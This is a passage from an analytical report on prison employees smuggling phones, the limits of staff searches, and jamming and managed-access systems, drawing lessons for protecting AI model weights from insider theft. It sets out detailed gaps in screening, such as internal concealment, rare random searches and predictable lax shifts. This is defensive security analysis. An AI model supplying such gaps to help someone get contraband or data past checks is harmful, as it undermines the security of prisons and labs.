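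Some staff skip most of these steps. Gangs recruit people to apply for prison jobs, so a new officer may be working for them from the first day. Another Georgia officer said she had been smuggling since she was a cadet, buying tobacco for $40 and selling it for $500. She seems to have been motivated by profit rather than manipulated into it.

Arrests are an unreliable basis for profiling likely smugglers. In Georgia, nearly eight in ten of the arrested employees were women, and nearly half of the women whose ages reporters could confirm were 30 or younger, according to the Associated Press' *At least 360 Georgia prison guards have been arrested for contraband*. But the state often hires young women with no law enforcement experience, so they would make up many of the arrests even if they were no more likely than anyone else to smuggle. A profile based on these arrests would also have missed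 the lieutenant, a man of 45 with more than two decades in the job.

### What a recruited officer can do

The fullest account of what happens once prisoners have recruited several officers comes from Baltimore's city jail. In April 2013, federal prosecutors charged 25 people, 13 of them officers, with helping a gang called the Black Guerilla Family run its business there, according to *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013), published by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A later indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, added 19 people, including 14 current and former officers. Courts convicted 40 of the 44 defendants, including 24 officers.

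According to the indictment, people outside bought phones and drugs and handed them to officers, who carried them in through the main entrances. Gang members inside had jobs that let them move around the jail, which helped the gang control the trade. Prisoners paid with prepaid debit cards, and the gang spent some of the profits on luxury cars.

The gang's leader in the jail, Tavon White, had arrived in 2009 to await trial. Prosecutors said that he and others started sexual relationships with officers to gain influence over them. White later admitted to relationships with four officers, all of whom became pregnant by him, according to *BGF Leader Tavon White Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison*, from the same federal prosecutors. He reportedly gave one of them a diamond ring and provided cars for three. Other officers took cash or a share of the profits.

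Besides carrying contraband, these officers arranged privileges for gang members and warned them about searches. In Georgia, a death-row prisoner paid an officer several thousand dollars for similar warnings and for information about other staff, by her own account. Employees there have also unlocked doors, helped launder money and looked away while drones made deliveries. A phone that arrives by drone may therefore depend on an officer who never touches it, so even an accurate count of what staff carry would understate their part in smuggling.

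In July 2025, two South Carolina grand juries, panels of citizens who investigate crimes with prosecutors, wrote that everyone who helps prisoners works for them, "whether officer, staff, or just someone on the outside". The South Carolina Attorney General's *State Grand Jurors issue rare report on continued problem of organized crime* (2025) quotes the juries' reports. The jurors also said that prisoners had groomed some of these helpers.

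The jurors had seen the cases prosecutors chose to bring, presumably among the worst. The attorney general was also using their reports to argue for permission to jam phones. Still, cases have continued. In April 2026, a grand jury indicted two officers over alleged relationships with prisoners at Lee Correctional Institution, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson announces two correctional officers indicted* (2026). One was accused of secretly marrying a man she was guarding.

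### Bribes and pay

In 2021, Texas prison officers started on about $36,000 a year, or $3,000 a month. One prisoner said that guards at his prison usually made $1,000 per package and got comfortable with an extra $3,000 a month. Three packages a month would therefore have doubled a new officer's salary, and the officer presumably paid no tax on the smuggling money.

Payments in Georgia have been similar. One officer took $7,000 over four months in 2018 for bringing in drugs hidden in noodle soup containers. Another was due to receive $10,000 for eight phones and more than a kilogram of methamphetamine, which she tried to bring in using a prison van. That $10,000 is about a quarter of a new Georgia officer's annual pay, which had risen to between $40,000 and $44,000 by the time the U.S. Department of Justice reported on the state's prisons in 2024.

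Officials in Texas asked lawmakers for money to raise wages, mainly to stop officers from leaving. Higher wages might also deter smuggling by giving officers more to lose, but buyers can respond with larger bribes. A phone sold for $800 to $1,500 in Texas prisons, so a package of ten was worth at least $8,000, and a gang that paid an officer $1,000 to carry it could afford to pay several times more. A 10% raise on a $36,000 salary is $3,600 a year, less than the bribes for four packages.

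Some prisoners could pay staff more than almost any employer would. Arthur Lee Cofield, held in one of Georgia's most secure units, used a contraband phone to steal $11 million from a film executive's account. A former warden, Jose Morales, said the phone showed $31 million in a bank account, and that Cofield claimed he could pay up to $10,000 for a phone. Morales suspected certain employees of supplying him but never caught them.

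Senior staff have taken bribes too. Reporters in Georgia found that since 2018 the state had arrested or fired at least a dozen sergeants and higher-ranking officers over contraband. Prosecutors also charged the warden of Smith State Prison with bribery. Better pay doesn't make someone incorruptible, although these cases can't show how many more officers would have smuggled on lower pay.

Peterson and Kim, two of the researchers behind the survey of 301 prisons in six states, tested statistically whether money, improper relationships and weak oversight helped to explain how much contraband each prison found. They found modest support for all three, but they measured pay by the average for the whole state. That gives only six salaries to compare, from states that also differ in many other ways. A state average also doesn't show whether a particular officer is short of money.

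AI engineers' higher pay makes them more expensive to bribe. This gives some protection against a small-time criminal but much less against a government that wants the model weights. Higher pay would also do little to deter someone with the motives of the young officer at Baldwin, who seems to have carried in a birthday present without being paid.

### The case for the staff

Prison departments usually admit that some employees smuggle but say that few do. After the Baltimore indictment, Maryland's head of prisons, Gary Maynard, said that 99% of officers did their jobs with integrity. Florida's department said that smugglers were a very low percentage of its employees and put most of the blame on long-serving prisoners who organise the trade. Texas officials pointed to drones and mail as well as staff, while Georgia's said that outsiders supplied most of the phones and drugs. But Jeff Ormsby,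 who leads one of the Texas officers' unions, said that "dirty staff is a big problem" and blamed low pay.

Most prison staff are probably honest. Georgia arrested at least 360 prison employees over contraband between 2018 and September 2023, or about 63 a year. Going by Justice Department figures, the state had roughly 1,900 officers in April 2023, when 60% of officer positions were vacant. Even with so few officers, 63 arrests a year is only about 3% of them, and the actual arrest rate was lower because the arrests include cooks, nurses and office workers. Arrests don't count smugglers who are never caught, but there would have to be a great many of them to make up a majority of staff.

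Even when most staff are honest, a few can bring in many phones. An officer who carries in ten phones once a month brings in 120 a year. Half of the state departments in the 2020 survey recovered 180 phones or fewer in the year, so two such officers could have brought in more phones than any of those departments found.

The argument about drones and throwovers is harder to settle. Between November 2021 and August 2023, Georgia recovered 12,483 phones and recorded 262 drone sightings and 346 throwovers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. To account for all the phones, those 608 deliveries would have had to carry about 20 each. A drone package intercepted in Texas held ten phones, and the delivery seized in Virginia in 2026 held 17. At ten phones each, the recorded deliveries would account for about half of Georgia's total.

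This calculation doesn't prove that staff brought in the other half. Georgia must have missed many deliveries, especially since it sometimes moved officers from the perimeter to fill gaps inside. If it noticed only half of them, ten phones a package would account for nearly every phone it found. Some of the phones had probably been inside for years. Drones have become more common since 2020, so the departments may have a stronger case now.

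Staff shortages make both routes easier. Empty posts along the fence make it easier to fly drones in, and officers can arrive for work unsearched because nobody is at the gate to check them. Shortages also push departments to hire people they might otherwise turn away. In Georgia, the Justice Department found personnel files in which background checks had raised concerns about criminal records, money problems or possible gang contacts, with no explanation of why the state had hired the person anyway.

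Even if most officers are honest, managers may not know which ones to trust with a secret. In Baltimore, investigators intercepted calls in which officers warned White that a search was coming, and he phoned other prisoners to pass on the warning. When senior officials wanted to search his gang's cells in February 2013, they kept the plan secret and brought in 30 officers from outside the city.

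## Searches of staff, visitors and prisoners

Baltimore's officials brought in outsiders because a search works only if the searchers want to find something and nobody warns the people they plan to search. Even then, searches miss phones, and each search method misses different ones.

### How each method finds a phone

In a pat search, an officer presses the outside of someone's clothes and bags by hand. This takes about two minutes per person in a US federal training video, according to the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contraband Interdiction Efforts* (2016). An officer can easily feel an ordinary smartphone this way, but some phones are only 5 centimetres long, and the officer can't detect anything inside the body. Strip searches are more thorough, but federal prisons can strip-search employees only on reasonable suspicion and with the approval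 of the warden or a deputy.

Metal detectors are quicker. People walk through an arch, or an officer passes a wand over them, and a phone with enough metal in it sets off an alarm. So do buttons and hair clips, according to CJTTEC's *Detecting and Managing Cell Phone Contraband*, a guide from a US centre that tests equipment for the justice system. An officer then has to work out what caused the alarm and may settle for a plausible explanation if a queue is building up. Federal rules tell screeners to be "reasonably assured", not "absolutely certain", that nobody is carrying anything forbidden. Metal detectors can also miss phones and SIM cards inside the body. Some memory cards are hardly bigger than a SIM card and could hold the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, so an AI company that relied on metal detectors would have a harder job than a prison.

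X-ray machines show what is in a bag, but the operator still has to recognise a phone among everything else. Large coolers and duffel bags slow this down, so at least six US states require staff to carry food and belongings in clear bags or containers. Federal prisons drafted a limit on bag size in 2004 but never enforced it. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report* (Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues, 2024) describes a British prison that let its staff scan fewer bags at busy times. The report drew on interviews with 183 staff and prisoners at 12 prisons.

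Body scanners like those in British prisons send X-rays through the whole person, so they can show a phone hidden internally. Phones show up clearly, but smaller items are harder to interpret. Some British staff without access to continuing training said they used common sense or would "blag it". One model in federal prisons gives a dose of less than 0.25 microsieverts per scan, about as much as an hour of natural background radiation. An employee scanned once a day on 230 days a year would receive the equivalent of about nine extra days of background radiation. Prisons still worry about repeated scans, even for prisoners who go out to work and return, and most staff come in more often than those prisoners do.

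Ferromagnetic detectors sense how iron and similar metals disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and they can also find phones inside the body. But in a 2016 field test that CJTTEC describes, their false alarm rates were 38% for permitted electronics and 76% for non-electronic objects, which frustrated officers. Many prisons also have a Body Orifice Security Scanner (BOSS) chair, which detects metal inside the body of the person sitting in it. It checks one person at a time and may miss a phone with very little metal.

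Dogs can learn to recognise the smell of a phone, even one that is switched off. A trained dog and handler can check a line of people or a room quickly, but only while they are on duty. The British prisons got less help from dogs at the gate than they had expected, partly because training took longer than planned. The dogs that the programme supplied for the gate were trained to find drugs, so they were unlikely to catch a member of staff who was carrying only a phone.

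Officers search cells for phones that are already inside the prison, but prisoners can respond by hiding them elsewhere. Federal officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government agencies for Congress, that phones often turned up in shared areas such as bathrooms and television rooms.

### Whom prisons search

In their 2020 survey of 20 state prison departments, Shukla and colleagues also asked which methods the departments used on whom. The table gives the share of departments that used each method.

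| Method | Prisoners | Security staff | Contractors | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pat search | 100% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Random pat search | 95% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Random body cavity search | 100% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Walk-through metal detector | 90% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Handheld metal detector | 95% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| X-ray inspection | 55% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Whole-body scanner | 45% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
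| BOSS chair | 55% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dogs | 75% | 60% | 55% | 65% |

Every department searched cells, and 95% searched the belongings of staff and visitors.

Departments treated staff much like visitors. Both groups were far less likely than prisoners to face searches that detect objects inside the body. Only two of the 20 departments used a BOSS chair on staff, and only seven used a whole-body scanner on security staff. An employee who hid a phone internally would therefore have had a good chance of getting it past the gate in most of these states if the metal detector missed it.

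These percentages count every department that used a method, regardless of how often. A department that patted down a few officers twice a year would count the same as one that did so every morning.

Britain has concentrated airport-style gate security at its riskiest prisons. In June 2025, a member of Parliament asked the government to consider compulsory scanning for all officers entering secure prisons. Dakin (2025) replied in *Prisons* that the 52 highest-risk sites had airport-style gate security. By November, 54 of the roughly 120 prisons in England and Wales had it. The others can search staff by hand, routinely or at random, if their local security plans provide for it.

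### Why staff face lighter searches

Introducing random searches of staff in US federal prisons took more than a decade of bargaining. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended searching staff on entry in 2003. In 2006, the Bureau of Prisons said it expected to search 5% of staff on each shift at least once a month. The union accepted metal detectors in 2007, but the bureau did not introduce random pat searches until 2013, and then set no minimum number. The union argued that the two sides had not finished negotiating the policy, and won its case in 2015. The bureau withdrew the policy that June and reinstated it in March 2016.

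Even when a search policy has been agreed, staff may not follow it at busy times. Gibson (2021), in *Department of Justice urges Bureau of Prisons to tighten security*, reported that in August 2021 the Inspector General warned of "urgent concerns" about staff entering federal prisons unsearched. Video from one prison had shown employees walking in with personal items. The Bureau of Prisons then ordered tighter screening, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees.

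The union argued that few employees smuggle and that random searches expose the rest to harassment and intimidation by managers. It was willing to accept searches based on reasonable suspicion. In two years, investigators confirmed contraband allegations involving 134 of about 40,000 federal prison employees, or about one in 300, which gives the union's argument some support. But searches based on suspicion will not catch an employee nobody suspects, and Georgia's lieutenant of more than two decades might well have been one.

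Searches also take time at shift changes, when prisons have the least to spare. At two minutes each, pat searches of 100 arriving officers would take 200 minutes. Five searchers could finish in 40 minutes, but the previous shift would have to wait to go home. US employers don't generally have to pay staff for incidental activities before a shift, so officers may not be paid for the time they spend queuing.

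Rank also makes searching awkward. In Britain, the staff who run the gate are junior to many of the people they search. One gate worker said officers would refuse to open their bags for someone of lower rank and say "get a boss down here". Two federal prisons put entry-level receptionists in charge of screening, but one reversed the decision after a receptionist accepted forbidden food from a visitor.

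An employee who sets off an alarm may face no penalty. Five of the seven federal prisons in the Inspector General's sample let staff take a forbidden item back to the car, and an officer at one prison gave colleagues three chances to pass the detector. Owning a second phone is neither illegal nor unusual, so smugglers can easily claim to have forgotten they were carrying it. Some states have a "point of no return" rule, under which staff can declare an item before screening begins, but after that officers confiscate and record whatever they find. This protects an officer who has honestly forgotten a phone and makes the excuse much less useful to a smuggler. An AI company could use the same rule for its engineers' phones.

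### What the evaluations found

The Office of the Inspector General counted how often federal prisons used their new power to pat-search staff at random. From January to September 2014, 109 prisons held 434 search sessions, about four each. The sessions covered 0.49% of roughly 89,000 shifts. High-security prisons held the fewest sessions, and only 8% of the sessions with a recorded start time took place on the evening shift. The average session lasted 38 minutes, which gave one officer time to search 19 people without a break, but one session lasted only one minute.

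The recorded sessions add up to 15,321 minutes. If one searcher had worked continuously at each, the bureau would have done about 7,700 searches in nine months. At that rate, the average federal prison employee would be randomly pat searched about once every four years. Prisons with several searchers at each session would have searched staff more often, but the bureau could not say how many people it had searched.

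Managers told the Inspector General that these searches had found no contraband on staff. Most still thought the searches deterred smuggling, as did officials in Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas. Because the searches were so rare, the lack of finds is weak evidence either way.

GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2011) found that the federal bureau, too, had adopted some phone detection technologies and dropped others without fully evaluating them. Its technology office once sent prisons a standard form for reporting test results, but gave up because they rarely returned it. All eight states that GAO consulted screened people at the entrance with equipment such as metal detectors or X-ray machines, and most were confiscating more phones each year. The increase doesn't show whether the screening was failing or the searches inside were improving.

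Texas prisons counted phones found before they reached prisoners, for instance in the mail room or outside the fence, separately from those found afterwards. Of the 1,193 phones found in 2010, 402, or about a third, were intercepted before they reached prisoners. The other two-thirds had already got past every check at the boundary, as had any phones that officers never found. If the number of phones inside was fairly steady, Texas was stopping at most about a third of those coming in. The count covers every smuggling route, so the share of staff-carried phones stopped could be higher or lower.

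Britain has spent much more on searching and has reported larger numbers. Its £100 million Security Investment Programme paid for body scanners at 74 men's prisons and stronger gate security at 49. Between July 2020 and March 2024, prisons carried out almost 520,000 scans on prisoners, and more than 53,000, about one in ten, appeared to show a hidden object. An earlier UK government announcement, *Over 10,000 attempts to smuggle contraband thwarted by X-ray body scanners*, treated each such result as a foiled smuggling attempt. In *Prisons*, a written answer to Parliament, Richards (2025) took the 53,000 as proof of the scanners' "clear impact".

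Government researchers Ramzan, Harries and colleagues (2024) noted in *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* that some of the 53,000 results could be false alarms and that staff might have scanned the same prisoner more than once. The scans also don't measure how common smuggling is, because official policy allows them only when staff have intelligence or reasonable suspicion. Staff didn't scan one another, so the results provide no evidence about employees who smuggle.

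Ramzan and colleagues could not measure the programme's effect. The government had introduced it across all closed men's prisons without a full pilot, which left no similar prisons to compare them with. The pandemic also arrived during the rollout and blocked some of the same smuggling routes. Intelligence analysts thought phones might be turning up more often in parcels of prisoners' property because scanners had made it harder to smuggle them in inside the body.

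Some prisons said they used the new gate security all the time, and others said they never did. Comparing them is unreliable because the prisons reported their own use, and those with enough staff to run the gate probably differed in other ways too. Interviewees described a few ways to get past the gate security. Some staff thought a smuggler could predict when the gate would be short-staffed or when a lenient colleague would be on duty. A corrupt employee might also be running the gate. Where prisons used it consistently, staff and prisoners generally believed it deterred smuggling, though many also thought more contraband was coming by drone or over the wall.

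The changes at Wormwood Scrubs, a London prison, are more encouraging. HM Inspectorate of Prisons found that positive random drug tests fell from about 35% at its 2025 inspection to 20% in the six months to January 2026, with no similar fall at other London prisons. But the prison had improved its support for drug users and its testing of prisoners suspected of drug use as well as searching staff and prisoners more rigorously, so the effect of the searches can't be separated from the rest. The same is true of an earlier scheme. According to the UK government's *10 Prisons Project sees drops in violence and drugs* (2019), drug use halved in a year at ten of the most challenging prisons after the government strengthened security, leadership and standards together. Prisons chosen because they are doing unusually badly also tend to improve somewhat even without intervention.

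There is little other evidence. Corrective Services NSW, the prison service of New South Wales in Australia, found evidence for the "potential" of body scanners to detect contraband less invasively than existing searches, but this does not show that less contraband got in. New Jersey overhauled its prison department, but there seems to be no published evaluation of the effect on smuggling. The state recovered 249 phones between July 2010 and February 2011, but it had only just begun to count them, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The Office of Justice Programs' *Interdiction Technologies and Strategies for Contraband Cell Phones* (2022) noted how little research there was on whether phone detection technologies work. No controlled trial of staff searches seems to have appeared since.

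### One delivery or twenty

Even without a measured success rate, we can work out how a carrier's risk grows with the number of deliveries. Suppose a prison searches everyone on one shift in ten, chosen at random, and a search finds half of the phones. Each delivery then has a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, chance of being caught and a 95% chance of succeeding. The chance that 20 deliveries in a row succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the prison has about a 64% chance of catching the carrier by then.

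The table applies the same assumption, that a pat search finds half of the phones, to other policies. Florida required its prisons to search at least 25% of officers at random, which the table uses as a monthly minimum for officers who work 20 shifts a month. The federal row uses the generous assumption that every search session in 2014 covered everyone on the shift.

| Policy | Risk per delivery | First delivery succeeds | Carrier caught within 20 deliveries |
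|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every shift | 50% | 50% | almost certain |
| Everyone, one shift in ten | 5% | 95% | 64% |
| Florida's minimum | about 0.6% | 99.4% | 12% |
| Federal prisons, 2014 | about 0.25% | 99.8% | 5% |

Searches therefore work much better against a habitual smuggler than against someone who needs to succeed only once. An officer who brings in phones to sell every month risks getting caught each time. An engineer who wants to copy a model's weights may need to take only one drive out of the building, and even a search on every shift would miss it half the time. The company can't search people more often than every time they pass, so to do better it would need a search that finds more.

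The calculation also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the phone, but a carrier with a good hiding place will probably use it again. Suppose half of all carriers have a hiding place that searches never find, and searches always catch the other half. The chance of catching a new carrier on the first delivery is still 5%. After 20 deliveries, the prison will have caught about 88% of the carriers whom searches can catch and none of the others, or 44% overall. Most of those still smuggling will be carriers whom the same kind of search will never catch, so it helps to vary the search method as well as the day.

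A 5% risk may still deter people. If getting caught costs a new Texas officer a year's pay of $36,000, a 5% risk means an average loss of $1,800, more than the $1,000 bribe for a package. At the federal search rate, the average loss is about $90. These figures leave out the threat of prosecution and the metal detectors that federal staff are supposed to pass through every day. However, the detectors are a weak deterrent if someone who sets one off can take the phone back to the car.

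### Costs and the staffing objection

A body scanner can cost up to $250,000, but prisons have had more trouble finding people to run the equipment. The British programme paid for extra gate staff, but short-staffed prisons often moved them to other work. One manager said the prison had recruited 12 support staff while losing 18. By March 2023, 42% of the support staff who typically run the gates had less than two years' experience, up from 27% three years earlier. Many of the staff trained on the new equipment had left.

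Searching everyone can also make a prison harder to run. Queues at British prison gates made some staff late for their shifts and delayed family visits, and disabled visitors struggled to stand for so long. Where the new equipment took up the waiting area, people had to queue outside in the rain.

A more serious objection is that searches will drive staff away. In the 2020 survey, 60% of departments named recruitment and retention as their most important problem, ahead of phones. If officers resign because they feel like suspects, searches will worsen the shortages that already make smuggling easier. In Britain, almost 19% of gate-level support staff left in the year to March 2023, compared with an average of 11.4% before the pandemic. The increase coincided with the new searches, but also with the pandemic and a rise in the cost of living, so it doesn't prove that searches made people leave.

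The interviews in Britain give the objection only limited support. Some staff resented the searches at first, but complaints faded, and some said morale improved because they felt safer and trusted their colleagues more. They also thought prisoners would put less pressure on an officer who could not easily get anything through the gate. Kerr and colleagues did find high turnover among the searchers, who found short staffing stressful and were bored when nobody was coming in. However, the interviews would have missed people who had already resigned over the searches, and no study seems to have compared resignations at prisons that search all their staff with resignations at those that don't.

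## Jamming, managed access and phone detection

Two-thirds of the phones that Texas prisons found in 2010 had already got past every check at the boundary. Prisons therefore also want a way to make phones useless once they are inside. They can jam a phone's signal, capture its calls on a private network, or locate it by its transmissions and ask the phone company to cut it off. These methods work the same way however the phone got in, so they could stop one carried in by a bribed officer as well as one flown in by drone.

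Jamming, managed access and phone detection work in prisons only because prisoners want phones mainly for calls and messages. An engineer who copies model weights onto a drive needs no signal and can carry the drive out in a pocket. At an AI facility, radio barriers would protect against a narrower threat, such as someone connecting a phone or wireless adapter to the contained system to give it a live link to the outside.

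### How jamming works

A phone connects by picking a tower's signal out of the background noise. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the phone loses its connection when the noise is too strong compared with the signal. Only the strength of each at the phone matters, so a very weak jammer in the same corridor can overpower a large tower several kilometres away.

Engineers usually give these strengths in decibels relative to one milliwatt (dBm). Each step of 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten in power, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −20 dBm is a hundredth of a milliwatt. To find how strong a signal is when it arrives, we subtract the path loss from the transmitted power. For a simple antenna and a clear path, plus any walls, the loss in decibels is

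L = 20 log₁₀(d) + 20 log₁₀(f) − 27.55 + W

where d is the distance in metres, f is the frequency in megahertz and W is the loss in the walls. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB, which leaves a quarter of the power.

Suppose a tower's signal at 850 megahertz arrives at a prison at −80 dBm. The outer wall weakens it by 15 dB, to −95 dBm in the middle of the building, but a phone held at a window gets the full −80 dBm. A jammer stands in the middle, and two inner walls between it and the window each weaken its signal by 12 dB. The table shows what three phones would receive from the tower and from jammers of two powers.

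| Where the phone is | Tower's signal | Noise from a 1 mW jammer | Noise from a 0.01 mW jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cell 10 m from the jammer, with no walls between | −95 dBm | −51 dBm | −71 dBm |
| At a window 10 m from the jammer, behind two inner walls | −80 dBm | −75 dBm | −95 dBm |
| Outdoors 20 m from the jammer, behind the outer wall | −80 dBm | −72 dBm | −92 dBm |

If a phone fails whenever the noise is stronger than the signal, the stronger jammer cuts off all three phones, including the one outdoors, which might belong to an officer or a neighbour. Its range is about 50 metres. The weaker jammer doesn't cut off phones more than about 5 metres away outdoors, but the prisoner at the window can still make calls. No power in between solves the problem, because any jammer strong enough to reach the window through the inner walls also reaches the phone outdoors.

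Micro-jamming limits interference outside the cells by using many weak jammers, each close to the cells it covers. A 0.01 mW jammer 2 metres from the window would easily cut off a phone at the window. But a window that lets the tower's signal in also lets the jammer's noise out, and this jammer would affect phones up to 28 metres away in line with the window. At a hundredth of that power, it would still just overpower the tower's signal at 2 metres, and the leak would shrink to about 3 metres. The prison would then need a jammer in or beside almost every cell, however, and a new tower nearby could overpower them all.

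Real buildings are more complicated than this example. Signals reflect off metal and leak along corridors, and a phone's connection slows before it drops. The example still shows why thick walls and empty land make jamming easier. A wall weakens both the tower's signal inside and the jammer's noise outside. Empty land gives the noise room to fade, but at a city jail with homes across the street, it must fade within a few metres.

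An AI company can more simply increase W. Shielding of 60 dB would cut the tower's signal from −80 to −140 dBm, too weak for an ordinary phone to use. Shielding transmits nothing, so it can't interfere with the neighbours' signals, and the draft laboratory standard by Thiergart and colleagues already calls for it in protected rooms. The company builds those rooms for the purpose, whereas a prison would have to line old cell blocks, which need windows and working radios for officers.

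### Capturing calls on a private network

Jamming disrupts every phone in range, while a managed access system, like the one in Mississippi, lets permitted phones through. Its base stations are inside the prison and normally use the commercial carriers' frequencies. When a phone tries to connect, the system intercepts the attempt and checks the phone's identifying information against a list of permitted phones. Listed phones can use the carrier's network as usual, but the system blocks calls, texts and data to or from the rest. Any phone can still make emergency calls.

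To capture a phone, the private network generally has to reach it with a stronger signal than the tower outside. The operator faces much the same problem as with a jammer. If the private signal is too weak, phones at windows will connect to the real tower, and if it is too strong, the network will capture phones in neighbouring homes and refuse them service.

Phones on 4G and 5G networks check that a network is genuine before using it, which makes them harder for managed access systems to capture. A newer version, sometimes called managed access evolved, solves this by becoming a roaming partner of each carrier, as a foreign network does for travelers. It then refuses service to contraband phones. The FCC, which licenses commercial radio use in the United States, says these systems are also easier to upgrade when carriers add frequencies.

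Both versions need the carriers' cooperation because an operator has to lease the right to use their frequencies. In 2013, when only a few states were testing or using managed access, operators found the leasing process slow and costly. The FCC simplified it in 2017 and required carriers to negotiate in good faith. By September 2025 it had processed more than 1,900 leasing arrangements in 31 states, for both managed access and detection systems. Presumably a prison needs a separate lease from each carrier it wants to cover, so the number of prisons would be smaller.

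### Finding a phone and cutting it off

Detection systems find phones by the radio signals they send. Some systems only receive signals, and estimate a phone's location by comparing what several receivers pick up. These need no separate licence. Others also transmit, which prompts a phone to send identifying information, and operators need a lease to use them.

A phone that is switched off sends no signal to detect, and officers have little time to reach one that a prisoner uses for two minutes a night. An alert also requires staff to search for the phone, so one at 3 a.m. may be of little use to a prison with two officers on the wing, and by morning the phone may be in another cell.

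Officials can avoid the search by asking the carrier to disable the phone remotely. The rules that the FCC (2021) adopted oblige carriers to do so, but only after the prison and its supplier have gone through several steps:

1. The supplier describes its system to the FCC, shows that it is legally and technically qualified, and submits a plan for testing it.
2. Once the FCC approves, the supplier may sell the system and try it out in prisons.
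3. The supplier tests it at each prison that will use it for disabling requests and certifies the result to the FCC.
4. An official whom the FCC has approved sends the carriers a list of phones to disable.

The tests matter because a system that misjudges a phone's location could disable the phone of a nurse, or of a driver on the road outside. But few prisons have completed the process. The FCC approved the first five applications from suppliers in 2023, two years after it adopted the rules. By September 2025 it had approved eight suppliers and 16 officials in seven states, and suppliers had certified systems at 38 sites. Based on the share that Peterson and colleagues surveyed, the country has roughly 1,500 state prisons, so at most about one in 40 could request that phones be disabled this way.

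To hurt the phone trade, officials also have to get phones disabled quickly. A British prisoner who rented out a phone could recover its price in ten nights. If officials took two weeks to identify that phone and have it disabled, the owner would already have made a profit and could buy another. A slow system would be much less of a nuisance to a dealer than to a prisoner who bought one phone to talk to his children.

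### What the tests measured

Federal prisons may use jammers, so the US government could test them long before states were allowed to. The Bureau of Prisons worked with the FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of radio, to find out whether micro-jamming could block calls from a phone in a housing unit. They tested it in January 2018 at the federal prison in Cumberland, Maryland, and later in South Carolina.

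NTIA published its results from South Carolina in 2019, and both supporters and opponents of jamming have cited them. In its 2025 proposal to allow jamming, the FCC wrote cautiously that the results "could be characterized" as showing that the technology could be effective. Opponents point to the effects outside. TIA (2026), a trade association for telecommunications companies, wrote that the study had established a risk of harmful interference both 20 and 40 metres from the jammer. Nobody had tested how much farther away a phone would have to be for the risk to disappear.

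These two readings are compatible. In the worked example above, the 1 mW jammer blocks the phone in the cell and also reaches phones 40 metres away outdoors. That creates a risk of interference, but calls would not necessarily drop. At many prisons, 40 metres from a housing unit is still inside the fence, where the people at risk would mostly be staff. TIA was also arguing against jamming, so it had no reason to mention findings that favoured jamming.

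The trials did not settle how much jamming would reduce phone use over months or years. The South Carolina report measured the jammer's emissions. Prisoners with a reason to defeat the system would presumably carry a phone around until they found a spot where it worked. If the jammers covered 198 of 200 cells, prisoners in the other two could charge others for access to their cells and phones.

There is more evidence on managed access, but most of it comes from the systems themselves. The Mississippi study by Grommon and colleagues, for instance, analysed call attempts that the state's system had blocked. If a phone at a window reached the real tower instead, its calls would not appear in the data. A count of blocked calls therefore has the same weakness as a count of seized phones.

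A better test would compare phone use before and after installation, using a measure that doesn't depend on the system. Separate receivers could count transmissions, or staff could carry test phones on each mobile network through every cell once a month. The price prisoners pay for phones would also be useful evidence, since it should fall if the system makes phones much less useful. Such evidence seems to be missing for managed access in American prisons.

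South Carolina's prisons already used technology to detect and disable phones, but in 2024 Bryan Stirling, then the head of the prison department, still wanted permission to jam signals. A year later, the state grand juries called phones the "principal tool" with which prisoners ran their criminal operations. This is some indirect evidence that detection and disabling had not largely solved the problem, since officials would otherwise have had little reason to keep asking for jamming. The state may not have installed the systems everywhere, however, so this is stronger evidence about the limits of its programme than about how well the technology can work.

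The juries also wrote that jamming would immediately eliminate criminal activity in the state's prisons. That is hard to believe, because prisoners can also organise crime through visitors, other prisoners and corrupt officers, and the Baltimore gang relied heavily on in-person help from officers. Even Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman who led the effort to allow jamming, said it would not be "a silver bullet" (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Confident Courts Will Back FCC on Cell Phone Jamming*).

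### Countries that already jam

Australia has allowed jammers for many years, but only in selected prisons, under an exemption for its prison services. By the FCC's account, trials there showed that jammers stopped prisoners from using phones without disturbing people outside. This is the most favourable evidence from abroad, and it suggests that the noise can be contained. But Australia presumably chose prisons where this would be easy.

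The results have been worse in dense cities. In Argentina, Brazil and Chile, people living near prisons with jammers have had blocked calls or poorer service. A jammer's signal weakens with distance, but a prison in a crowded neighbourhood has no empty land around it, which would explain much of the disruption.

Jammers inside New Zealand's prisons interfered with new safety systems, including the alarms that officers use to call for help, and the prison service removed them. The jammers were presumably compatible with the prisons' other equipment when they were installed. A prison that buys jammers therefore has to check them against every radio device it buys afterwards.

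India has jammed phone signals in prisons for some time. In 2024 the Delhi government was looking for new technology to block signals at three jail complexes, which suggests the existing jammers weren't doing enough. France uses jamming in some high-security prisons, and Canada announced a pilot project in 2025 aimed at both phones and drones.

These cases suggest that jamming can work where the site is favourable and someone keeps adjusting the jammers. They don't give a success rate, partly because governments that are pleased with a system seldom publish how many calls still get through.

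### How the United States came to allow it

Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits anyone from wilfully or maliciously interfering with the radio communications of a licensed or authorised station. For years the FCC took this to mean that state and local prisons could not use jammers, and most supporters of jamming agreed. As recently as July 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, told Georgia's attorney general that jamming was illegal and could endanger the public.

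Supporters therefore asked Congress to change the law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative David Kustoff introduced a bill in March 2025 that would have barred the FCC from prohibiting prisons' use of jammers in their housing units. A similar bill had died in the previous Congress.

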